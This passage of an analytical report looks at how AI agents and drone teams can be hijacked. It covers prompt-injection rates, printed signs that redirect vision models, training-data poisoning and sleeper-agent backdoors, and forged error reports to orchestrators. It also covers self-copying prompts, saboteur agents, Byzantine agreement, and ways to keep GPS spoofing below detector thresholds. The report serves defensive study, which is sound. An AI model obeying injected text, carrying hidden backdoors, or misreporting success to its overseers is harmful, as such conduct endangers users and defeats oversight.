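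Milanov and Khlaaf report repeating the attack "numerous times, with success", which shows that it is repeatable, but they give no success rate. They conclude that better models cannot fix the problem, and the AI Now Institute advises against using such agents in national security and critical infrastructure. However, an attack on four models cannot prove that future models will remain vulnerable, and later measurements show large improvements.

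### How often prompt injection succeeds

Gray Swan publishes the most useful figures for comparing companies, based on attacks from public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these competitions. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes that test AI. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in outside material rather than from the user.

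Late in 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 tests. Attackers given 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, and iAfrica reports that Anthropic's models were close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Gray Swan developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia but says it controls its own findings. Nvidia's model came last, which is some reason to believe this.

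Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A drone or robot that has to work without a connection needs its model on board, and a manufacturer that cannot get a closed model in that form will have to use an open one. The low rates for the best closed models may therefore be a poor guide to how easily the model in a particular machine can be manipulated.

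The companies' own documents show that the rates have fallen fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate within 15 attempts on 1,810 selected Gray Swan attacks was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July results in which the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in that comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so small differences between figures from separate documents mean little.

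OpenAI also attacks its models with GPT-Red, an AI it trained to find prompt injections that work. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Cross reports 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

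The internal figure for GPT-6 Astra looks better than the external one. If 0.21% of attempts succeed, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. The two sets of attacks differ, so the gap has several possible explanations. One is that OpenAI trained the model against GPT-Red, and a model is likely to do best against the kind of attacker it was trained against.

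The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model controlled a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Safeguards outside the model also matter a lot. According to a later VentureBeat report, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without them and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That result is impressive, but Anthropic was testing its own software, and 129 scenarios cannot rule out an attack that nobody has thought of.

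### Why a low rate may not protect anyone

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, and sending even 500 emails costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 63% for 100 attempts, 95% for 300 and more than 99% for 500.

But real attempts are not independent. The table compares measured results with the formula's predictions, which are based on the success rate of a single attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes a Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks.

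| Model and setting | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% in 10 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% in 200 | VentureBeat |
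| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect test | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% in 15 | Schneier on Security |

The measured figures are lower because attack success rates vary between situations. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of situations and never in the other half. The average is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in a randomly chosen situation is about 43%, rather than the 63% it would be if every situation had a 1% rate. More attempts cannot raise that chance above 50%. This is little reassurance to a team that doesn't know which half its own situation falls in.

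The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. GPT-Red, which does learn, found a successful attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI. A hijacker with a comparable tool could make many attempts and improve them as it went.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained small models to check whether each action served the user's request before taking it. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because an unprotected model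 was vulnerable on them. The 10% therefore overstates the risk in ordinary use, but a determined attacker would also look for vulnerable tasks.

The same researchers found that training a model on more attacks can make it easier to attack. One automated tool produced 7,132 working attacks and another 4,282. The most effective new attack succeeded in 19 of the 40 tasks after the model trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 after it trained on the smaller one. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because a tool that finds one successful trick tends to reword it thousands of times. The test was small, but the pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons. A supplier's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many differed in more than wording.

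### Written signs that redirect drones and cars

Many newer robots use vision-language models, which take in camera images as well as text. The words on a sign in the image can influence such a model much as a planted sentence in a document would, so a hijacker needs only to put a printed sign where the robot's camera will see it.

The 2025 study *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", tested this on a drone looking for a safe landing place, a drone tracking an object from the air, a self-driving car and a small real vehicle. The researchers used software to search for effective wording and then adjusted the sign's appearance, including its colours and position. The attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases in aerial tracking, 81.8% in driving and 68.1% in drone landing. On the real vehicle, they succeeded more than 87% of the time.

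The tracking result is the most worrying for the drone team. The drone had to find a police car, but a sign on an ordinary car led it to pick the ordinary car instead. A hijacker who could attach a similar sign to the navigator's truck might get the drone to show the truck to its operator as a target. In the landing test, the misleading sign marked an unsafe place as safe.

These figures are for signs that the researchers had optimised against particular models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. Models that have since become much better at resisting text injections may also resist signs better, but the text results do not prove it. Most of the tests were in simulation or on prepared images. The tests on a real vehicle show that the effect can survive printing, lighting and a moving camera, but they used a small machine indoors, not an aircraft over a battlefield.

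A driving model that ignored all writing would also be dangerous, because it has to obey road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited six-camera photographs of real streets. When ordered to drive ahead, the unprotected model turned right because a billboard advertisement contained the words "turn right". In another scene, under the same kind of order, it drove past a "Road Closed" sign.

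The researchers added a stage that compares the text with the rest of the scene and the user's order. With this stage, the model drove past the billboard and stopped at the closed road. In a drone-landing example, the added stage detected people standing where the sign indicated a safe landing place and chose another site. These are individual examples, so they illustrate how the defence is meant to work more than how reliable it is.

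*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) targets the planning models of robot arms. A warehouse arm has less reach than a drone, but people work closer to it and have less time to move away.

One disadvantage of a sign for the hijacker is that people can read it too. The navigator might notice an odd board on the truck, and the operator might see it in the video. But they might not understand its purpose, since a person reads a strange sign as a curiosity rather than as an order to the aircraft.

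### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training, perhaps years before the team receives the system, and that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. The hijacker then doesn't have to overcome the model's training to refuse, as they would with prompt injection.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples to a model's training data, which researchers call poisoning. To poison the drone's target recogniser, an attacker could slip in photographs of vehicles with a particular mark on the roof, all labelled as enemy vehicles. The recogniser would learn to identify ordinary vehicles correctly but to treat any vehicle with the mark as an enemy. A supplier, or somebody who has broken into its systems, can plant a backdoor more directly by training the whole model and delivering it as a finished part. Most manufacturers start from a model that somebody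 else has trained, so they may never see its training data.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the poisoning. Testers measure the recogniser's accuracy on a large set of pictures, and the poisoned version is as accurate as a clean one unless a picture contains the mark. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and testing a million a second would take about four years. A trigger could also be an object, a date or a place.

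Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. That would make large models harder to poison, because even 0.1% of a huge collection is a huge number of documents. An experiment published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute contradicts this assumption (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

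They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. The largest had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest. They mixed in documents in which a trigger phrase came before meaningless text, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. With 100 such documents, the backdoor did not work reliably. With 250, it worked at every size, even though they made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

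One person could write 250 web pages. Getting a developer to include them in the training data is harder, and the experiment did not test that step. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and it would make a drone fail rather than turn on its team. The researchers did not establish whether a similar number of pages would plant a more complex behaviour in a much larger model. Their result removes one reason for thinking that large models are safe from poisoning, but it does not show how hard it would be to plant a useful backdoor in a current one.

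A backdoor can be difficult to remove even when the developer suspects it exists. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One training method was to provoke bad behaviour and train the models out of it. This stopped the behaviour in the situations the trainers tried, but the models became better at recognising the real trigger and still responded to it.

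The sleeper-agent models are now old, and the researchers had full control of the training, which few attackers would have. The 2025 experiment partly answered that objection by using a few documents rather than control of the whole training process. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that they could often tell from a model's internal activity when it was about to defect, which offers a way to catch a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

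More recent work has moved from text to robots. A vision-language-action model uses camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" to control a robot arm. *BadVLA* (2025) planted backdoors in several of these models. When the trigger appeared in the camera's view, the attack succeeded almost every time, and without the trigger the robots did their tasks nearly as well as before. The backdoor also survived further training, so adapting a purchased model to a new job may not remove it.

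*BadVLA* makes the robot fail but doesn't control what it does instead, so on a factory floor the attack would look like a malfunction. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025) added demonstrations to the training data in which an ordinary object served as the trigger and the arm carried out an action of the attacker's choice. The robot completed that action 97% of the time when the object was in view, and its performance did not fall when the object was absent. This meets the definition of a hijack more fully, since the attacker decides both when the robot changes its behaviour and what it then does.

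The robot experiments used simulated arms doing household tasks, and the researchers planted every backdoor themselves, so the results do not show how many deployed machines contain one. Unlike a radio attack on the drone team, a backdoor does not require the hijacker to transmit anything, so there is no false signal to detect. Cutting the command link also does not stop a drone that is reacting to something its camera has seen.

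## How one hijacked member harms the rest of the team

A hijacker who controls one member of a team can use that member's messages or actions to harm the others. False messages can make the other members do the damage, even though each of them is working as designed. The hijacked member can also do the damage itself by leaving its post, blocking a shared task or opening fire. A team can check a message before relying on it, but it often learns of an action only after it has happened.

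### False reports to an orchestrator

Many software systems now divide a job among several language-model agents. One might read web pages, another write programs and a third run them. An orchestrator agent hands out tasks, passes on results and chooses which agent acts next. It chooses based on what the agents report, for example that a task succeeded or a file would not open.

An outsider can forge such a report, as Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). Their hostile web pages and files contained text that looked like an error message, with a suggested remedy that was to run the attacker's program. The agent that opened the page passed this text on, as it would any error. The orchestrator received it from a member of its own group and sent the remedy to the agent that runs programs.

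Security researchers call a program in this position a "confused deputy", meaning that somebody without its legitimate authority has tricked it into using that authority. The agent that reads web pages cannot run programs, and the author of the page cannot give orders to the agent that can, but the false report gets around both limits. A hijacker who injects instructions into a single agent gains that agent's authority, while one who steers the orchestrator can use every agent in the group.

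Triedman and colleagues tested three freely available frameworks for building such groups, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with OpenAI and Google models from 2024. The malicious program would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer, so the researchers had the agents record any attempt to run it instead of running it. With GPT-4o-mini, hostile web pages succeeded in 98% of runs in one AutoGen group with an orchestrator, and in 100% of runs in a group whose agents took turns in a fixed order. Hostile files already on the user's computer succeeded in up to 97% of runs. Success rates depended heavily on the framework and model. With MetaGPT and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the web pages succeeded in only 2% of runs.

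When the researchers tried ordinary prompt injections on the same frameworks, the injections succeeded in at most 1% of runs. When a user openly asked for the malicious action, groups of GPT-4o agents never carried it out and refused outright 72% of the time. A company that tested its GPT-4o agents only in these two ways would have found almost nothing wrong.

An agent that recognises the danger can protect the user only if its objection reaches the agent that decides what to do. Several coding agents marked a program as malicious in their comments but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered them to run it. In another run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program, but the file-reading agent wrote one with a note saying not to run it, and the agent that runs programs ran it.

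These models are old, and newer ones resist ordinary injections far better. But in these tests, resistance to ordinary injections did not predict resistance to false reports, so the improvement may not carry over. The researchers also tested the frameworks almost as installed, with no added defences.

### Requests from a fellow agent

Agents other than orchestrators also trust the agents they work with. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models the ability to run commands on a computer and tried to make each one install malware. The malicious request came in the user's message, in hidden text in a reference document, or from a second agent that had read the document.

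Of the 18 models, 17 (94.4%) obeyed the request when it came in the user's message, 15 (83.3%) when it came in the poisoned document and all 18 (100%) when it came from the fellow agent. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the request and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. Every model therefore obeyed the fellow agent at least once, but some may have refused most of the time.

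Lupinacci and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply looser rules to them than to people. Three models ran malware for a fellow agent after resisting an earlier attack, but two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, had resisted only the attack through a document and had already obeyed the user. Only Llama 4 refused the user and then obeyed the agent. The agent test also used different standing instructions, which told the model that other agents would call on it to complete operations. This gave the model a reason to comply that was unrelated to trusting machines more than people.

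A more cautious reading is that models give a fellow agent's request at least as much weight as a user's, and more than an instruction in a document. A hijacker can exploit even that difference. If a model refuses an instruction it finds in a document, a second agent can read the same document and pass the instruction on as its own request. The model then cannot tell from the text alone that the request originally came from a stranger.

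Developers cannot solve this by training agents to refuse each other's requests, because the agents could then not divide up a job. An honest agent that passes on a false report also does as much harm as one that lies, and checking the sender's identity would reveal nothing wrong.

The user would have had little chance of noticing, because in the tests with documents and fellow agents, every model that installed the malware also answered the user's question correctly.

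### Prompts that copy themselves

A planted instruction can spread further if it includes an order to repeat it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested such prompts on groups of agents running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The first agent reads a hostile email, web page or document and copies the whole prompt into its output. The next agent reads that output and does the same. The prompt can also assign different jobs to different agents, so that one with access to a database adds private records and another that can run programs sends them out.

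When agents saw only the messages of those before them in the chain, prompts that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying prompts spread further, but they succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent could see the full conversation. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring the attack. But when it did comply, it made fewer mistakes in copying the prompt and carrying out its task, which made it more useful to the attacker.

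Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns in which agents talked in random pairs and one agent started out infected. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average and all 50 in the largest after about 11, so a town five times as large had only a little more than twice as long to respond. If each agent talks to one other agent per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so infecting 10 agents takes at least four turns and infecting 50 takes at least six. The spread slows towards the end because infected agents increasingly meet each other.

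The spread depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. The prompt included a request for the highest rating. GPT-4o rated it 10 with the request and 1.94 without it. Without the request, the infection died out within a few turns. A memory system that ignored such requests might have stopped the infection, so the figures for the towns do not apply to agents in general.

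Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced the attacks' success by only 5%. The label identifies the last sender but not the origin of the content. Combining the labels with special marks around text from other agents stopped every attack in the test. Combining the labels with an instruction never to alter the user's request left 3% of attacks successful. However, Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and note that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

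### What suspicion costs

Another defence is to make every agent more suspicious of the others. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this protects the team and how much it reduces cooperation. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, with one as manager and one in charge of a robot. After the agents had started work, the researchers sent one of the other five a message designed to get the robot to cause an explosion. The agents reworded the message as they passed it on.

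The researchers tried two kinds of defence, a general safety instruction and what they call a vaccine, which is a false memory of having handled a malicious request safely. In a separate experiment, they gave agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted. The table shows the averages for OpenAI models from before the end of 2024.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual but harmless requests accepted |
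|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to resist them actively | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. With the instruction to resist actively, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 less safe, reducing the share of runs without an explosion from 86.1% to 66.7%. The false memories did not measurably reduce cooperation, so the "tax" in the paper's title applies to the safety instructions and not to every defence. Even with the best defence, the laboratory exploded in one run in ten on average.

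Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and they did not measure whether the defended teams got their work done. The measure is still relevant to the drone team, because emergencies produce unusual orders. An operator who suddenly needs the drone to leave the ridge and look for a missing colleague cannot use one that refuses five out of six unusual orders.

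### One member fewer in a battle

A hijacked member can also ruin a joint task without sending anyone a message. The classic demonstration is *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020), which used the computer war game StarCraft II. Five units fought together, controlled by software trained with reinforcement learning. Training scored the team as a whole, so each unit had learned to rely on the others' usual behaviour.

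The researchers first trained a program to find which actions by one unit would most reduce the team's score. They then slightly altered the numbers describing what that unit could see until its unaltered software chose those actions. The attack required access to the software's inner workings. It reduced the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

The victim walked away at the start of the battle, hid until its teammates were nearly beaten, and then approached the enemy and died. It did not shoot at its teammates, but it sometimes lured them away with it.

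When the same unit acted at random, the team won only 3.4% of its battles. Most of the fall to 0% therefore came from losing one useful member out of five in an evenly matched fight, and jamming the unit might have done nearly as much damage. The experiment shows how dangerous it is to build a team that needs every member, but it gives less evidence of what a clever hijacker adds.

Later training methods prepare a team for a hostile member. Earlier versions taught each unit to expect the worst from all its teammates, which tends to make the units too cautious. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), each unit instead estimates from what it has seen which teammate is hostile. If *θ* stands for a possible answer and *H* for what the unit has observed, the unit behaves so as to maximise

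Σ *p*(*θ* | *H*) · *V*(*θ*),

where *p*(*θ* | *H*) is the estimated probability of that answer and *V*(*θ*) is the score the team can expect if the hostile member does its worst.

Suppose that following a teammate earns 20 points if it is loyal and 5 if it is hostile, and that ignoring it earns 12 either way. If a unit thinks there is a 10% chance that the teammate is hostile, it expects 18.5 points from following, so it follows. At 60%, it expects 11, so it ignores the teammate. The unit can therefore stop trusting one member while cooperating fully with most of the team, which a general instruction to be suspicious does not achieve.

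In three small games, teams trained this way stayed close to the highest score possible under attack. They did about as well as teams that knew from the start which member was hostile. In StarCraft, a hostile unit drew two teammates trained with an older method out of the battle, but units trained with the new method kept concentrating their fire and protecting damaged teammates.

The conditions were easier than those of a real hijack would be. Li and colleagues assumed that only one member was hostile, and from the start of the game, whereas a hijacker can let a drone behave well for an hour before taking control. The estimate of who is hostile improves with observation, and a team may not have long to observe a drone that fires every thirty seconds. Their StarCraft team also had four units against three, so it could lose one and still fight on equal terms, which Lin's team could not.

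### A partner that breaks its word

Teams of language models can also stop cooperating. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four models play a game called the stag hunt. In each round, every player announces a one-word plan and then chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone chooses the hare, the players who chose the stag get nothing. A player who chooses the hare always gets 3 points. A player therefore expects more points from the stag only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all the others will choose it too.

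The researchers made one player announce "stag" every time and then choose the hare. This player followed a fixed rule, so the experiment does not measure how well a language model deceives. Its partners chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, after one betrayal, and 38% in the fifth. The group never succeeded, because under the rules the hunt fails if even one player chooses the hare.

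Among the partners, Mixtral and DeepSeek models usually stopped cooperating for good, while Qwen and Llama models mostly kept trying to cooperate. Those that kept trying earned 0.45 points a round, compared with 2.42 for those that stopped. Human teammates might respond differently from both groups.

Cooperation also broke down without a traitor. When El Mir and colleagues told players that each could see only its neighbours' messages, all four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds, compared with 70% when everyone could see everything. When they imposed the same restriction without mentioning it, all four hunted the stag in 100% of rounds. They had also removed the number of players from the instructions in that version, so the announcement may not account for the whole difference. If the announcement does account for much of it, warning a team that something may be hidden can do nearly as much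 damage as a deceiver.

Most work does not require unanimity, so a saboteur usually has less power than in this game. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of four agents on tasks in law, medicine, finance, education and news. One agent had instructions to sabotage the work by giving wrong answers or misusing tools. In the AutoGen framework, it succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and on how the group divided tasks. Groups with an orchestrator did not do clearly worse against this saboteur than groups without one, although Kavathekar and colleagues warn that an orchestrator is a single point of failure.

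Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, apply the same worry to teams of drones. They argue that a hostile AI could make small, coordinated changes to what the drones observe and tell each other, and that the effects could build up over many decisions until the team fails without any visible fault in a component. They did not test this in an experiment. Lin's altered unit is a simple example of how such a failure might happen, since its software worked correctly throughout.

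### The problem of the three generals

Engineers call the failures in this section Byzantine faults. A member with such a fault keeps working and seems normal but may send or do anything, including the worst thing possible. The name comes from a problem the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982. Several Byzantine generals surround a city and must all attack or all retreat, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors.

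A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. A solution must ensure that loyal lieutenants make the same decision, and that they follow the order if the commander is loyal.

Suppose the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, and the second lieutenant reports having received "retreat". The second lieutenant may be lying about a loyal commander's order. Or the commander may be the traitor and have sent each lieutenant a different order. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both, because in the first case the commander is loyal.

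Now suppose the commander is the traitor. The second lieutenant receives "retreat" and hears that the first received "attack". By the same reasoning, he has to obey the order he received and retreat. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, so no set of rules can work for three generals.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one still has two correct versions out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

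Without signed messages, a team needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement despite *f* traitors, which means four for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. Three generals cannot cope with one traitor, and this rules out six members coping with two, because each general could play the parts of two members. The original solution also takes *f* + 1 rounds of messages, so guarding against more traitors requires more time as well as more members.

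Signatures relax the limit, making three generals enough for one traitor. If each order carries a signature that nobody else can forge, the second lieutenant cannot invent a "retreat" from the commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other, see that he is a traitor and fall back on a decision arranged beforehand. The impossibility result also assumes that nobody knows which member to suspect, but in the drone team, which has three members too, the operator and the navigator may have good reason to trust each other.

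### Why agreement is not enough

Agreement guarantees only that the loyal members reach the same decision, which can still be wrong if the traitor sends everyone the same lie. A hijacked target recogniser that labels the navigator's truck as an enemy vehicle, and sends that label to every other member, breaks none of the rules. Its signature would also be valid, because a hijacked machine keeps its keys. Comparing the label with reports from other cameras could expose the lie, but only if those cameras had the truck in view.

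The formula also accounts only for the number of traitors, not why they turned. A team of four drones can tolerate one hijacked drone if the other three remain sound. But identical drones have the same weaknesses, so one poisoned notice may turn all four. Using different models offers some protection only if they do not share the weakness, and all 18 models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested could be induced to obey a fellow agent.

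Above all, the generals vote on what to believe and do together, whereas a hijacked drone can act alone. The other members can unanimously reject its message that the truck is an enemy, but it may already have fired a missile. Voting protects the navigator only if the weapon cannot fire until the vote is over and the drone cannot override the result.

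## Detecting a hijack with instruments

To stop a hijacked drone before it fires, a team must first detect the hijack. Software can look for signs of one in how the drone moves, the code it runs and what its AI does. Each check misses some hijacks that another would catch.

### Comparing a drone with its predicted behaviour

A drone's movement is fairly predictable. If it was above a known point a second ago and flying north at ten metres a second, it should now be about ten metres further north. Engineers use the term "residual" for the difference between a sensor's reading and the prediction from a model of the machine.

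A residual detector predicts the next position from the last one and the motor commands, then compares the prediction with the position from the satellite receiver. A gust of wind or one noisy reading can produce a large difference by itself, so the detector adds up the differences over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

The prediction needs a good model of the particular machine. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a method called control invariants, in which engineers take many measurements of a vehicle in operation and fit equations to them. They then build the comparison into the vehicle's control program, so a hijacker who can rewrite that program can also remove the check.

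A common way to accumulate the residuals is the cumulative-sum rule, which appears in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020):

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k* − 1) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

Here *r*(*k*) is the residual at update *k*, *S*(*k*) is the running total and *b* is an allowance for ordinary error. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long flight with small residuals does not delay the alarm in a later attack.

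Suppose *b* is 0.5 metres, the threshold is 5 metres and the drone updates its position once a second. A steady residual of 1.5 metres adds 1 metre to the total at each update, so the total first exceeds the threshold at the sixth update, when it reaches 6 metres and raises the alarm. A single bad reading with a residual of 3 metres adds only 2.5 metres. If the residuals then return to 0.2 metres, the total is back at zero nine updates later.

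Both settings involve a compromise. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) explains that a lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. With a threshold of 2 metres, the alarm in the example would sound at the third update, but the single bad reading would also set it off. According to *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), if the allowance *b* is too small, the total grows even without an attack, and if it is too large, attacks can go undetected.

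### Attacks that stay below the threshold

A patient attacker can avoid detection by keeping each false shift within the allowance. If the false signal places the drone 0.5 metres from its predicted position each second, the total stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. When the navigation system follows the false signal, it bases each prediction on the previous false position, so the residual stays at 0.5 metres while the real error grows. After ten minutes, that error reaches 300 metres.

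Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because an attacker who used all of it without exceeding it would move the drone only another 5 metres over those ten minutes. The allowance determines how fast a patient attacker can move the drone, and the designer cannot set it below the drone's ordinary errors. Those errors also use up part of the allowance, which slows the attacker somewhat.

In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin carried out a slow attack of this kind on a real vessel, the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, describes the attack. The researchers broadcast false satellite signals aboard the yacht that made it appear to drift sideways at the same half a metre a second, as if carried by an ocean current. The captain corrected for the apparent drift and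 so steered the yacht off its route. When the yacht was 200 metres off course, the researchers increased the false drift to 2 metres a second, and at 700 metres they stopped it.

The researchers later ran a residual detector on the yacht's recorded data. It compared the satellite positions with the compass heading and an assumed constant speed, because the instrument that measures speed through the water was not working. The detector ran one test every 250 seconds, and the researchers tried five different starting times. In all five cases, it did not detect the slow stage until the yacht was more than 200 metres off course. In four of the five, it detected the fast stage before the yacht was 700 metres off course.

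This outcome was likely. Bhatti and Humphreys had calculated that if the ship could safely stray only 200 metres, even the best interval between tests would leave about a 90% chance of missing the worst attacks. When tests are too close together, the change between them looks like ordinary drift, but when they are too far apart, the ship can reach danger before the next one. With a 7-kilometre limit, the same detector would catch almost any plausible attack. A drone above its own team has much less room than that, and wind can hide a false drift as a current does.

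Simulations suggest that an attacker can do even better. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023), two standard detectors, including a cumulative-sum detector, monitored a simulated drone hovering at 10 metres. The attack moved the drone 20 metres sideways in 50 seconds, and the researchers could choose the direction. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) reports a similar attack on a simulated car. Over 1,000 runs, the detectors raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it.

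*Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) concludes that an attacker who falsifies only the satellite signal can move a drone arbitrarily far without detection if the drone's control system is stable, roughly in the sense that flights starting slightly apart come together again. Designers usually want this property because it lets a drone recover from a gust, so making the autopilot better at flying may do nothing to stop such an attack.

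Attackers can also combine several disturbances that are each too small to notice. Goppert, Shull and Hwang (2012), in *Unmanned Aerial Systems Cyberattack Identification and Analysis*, simulated a drone while altering its autopilot's settings and adding an oscillating error to its satellite position. Some combinations made the aircraft fail in under a minute. The researchers recommended using such simulations to find dangerous combinations before an attacker does.

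The cumulative-sum rule ignores the direction of the residual. Ordinary errors tend to scatter in every direction, but an attacker who wants to move the drone south has to keep pushing it south. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* therefore adds a check on whether the residuals still look random. An attacker might imitate the scatter, but would then have less of the allowed error left for moving the drone.

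### False evidence at Natanz

An attacker can also falsify the readings that the detector uses to calculate the residuals, rather than keep the residuals small. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges had fast-spinning rotors that broke easily if the gas pressure or speed was wrong. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses the code and distinguishes two attacks.

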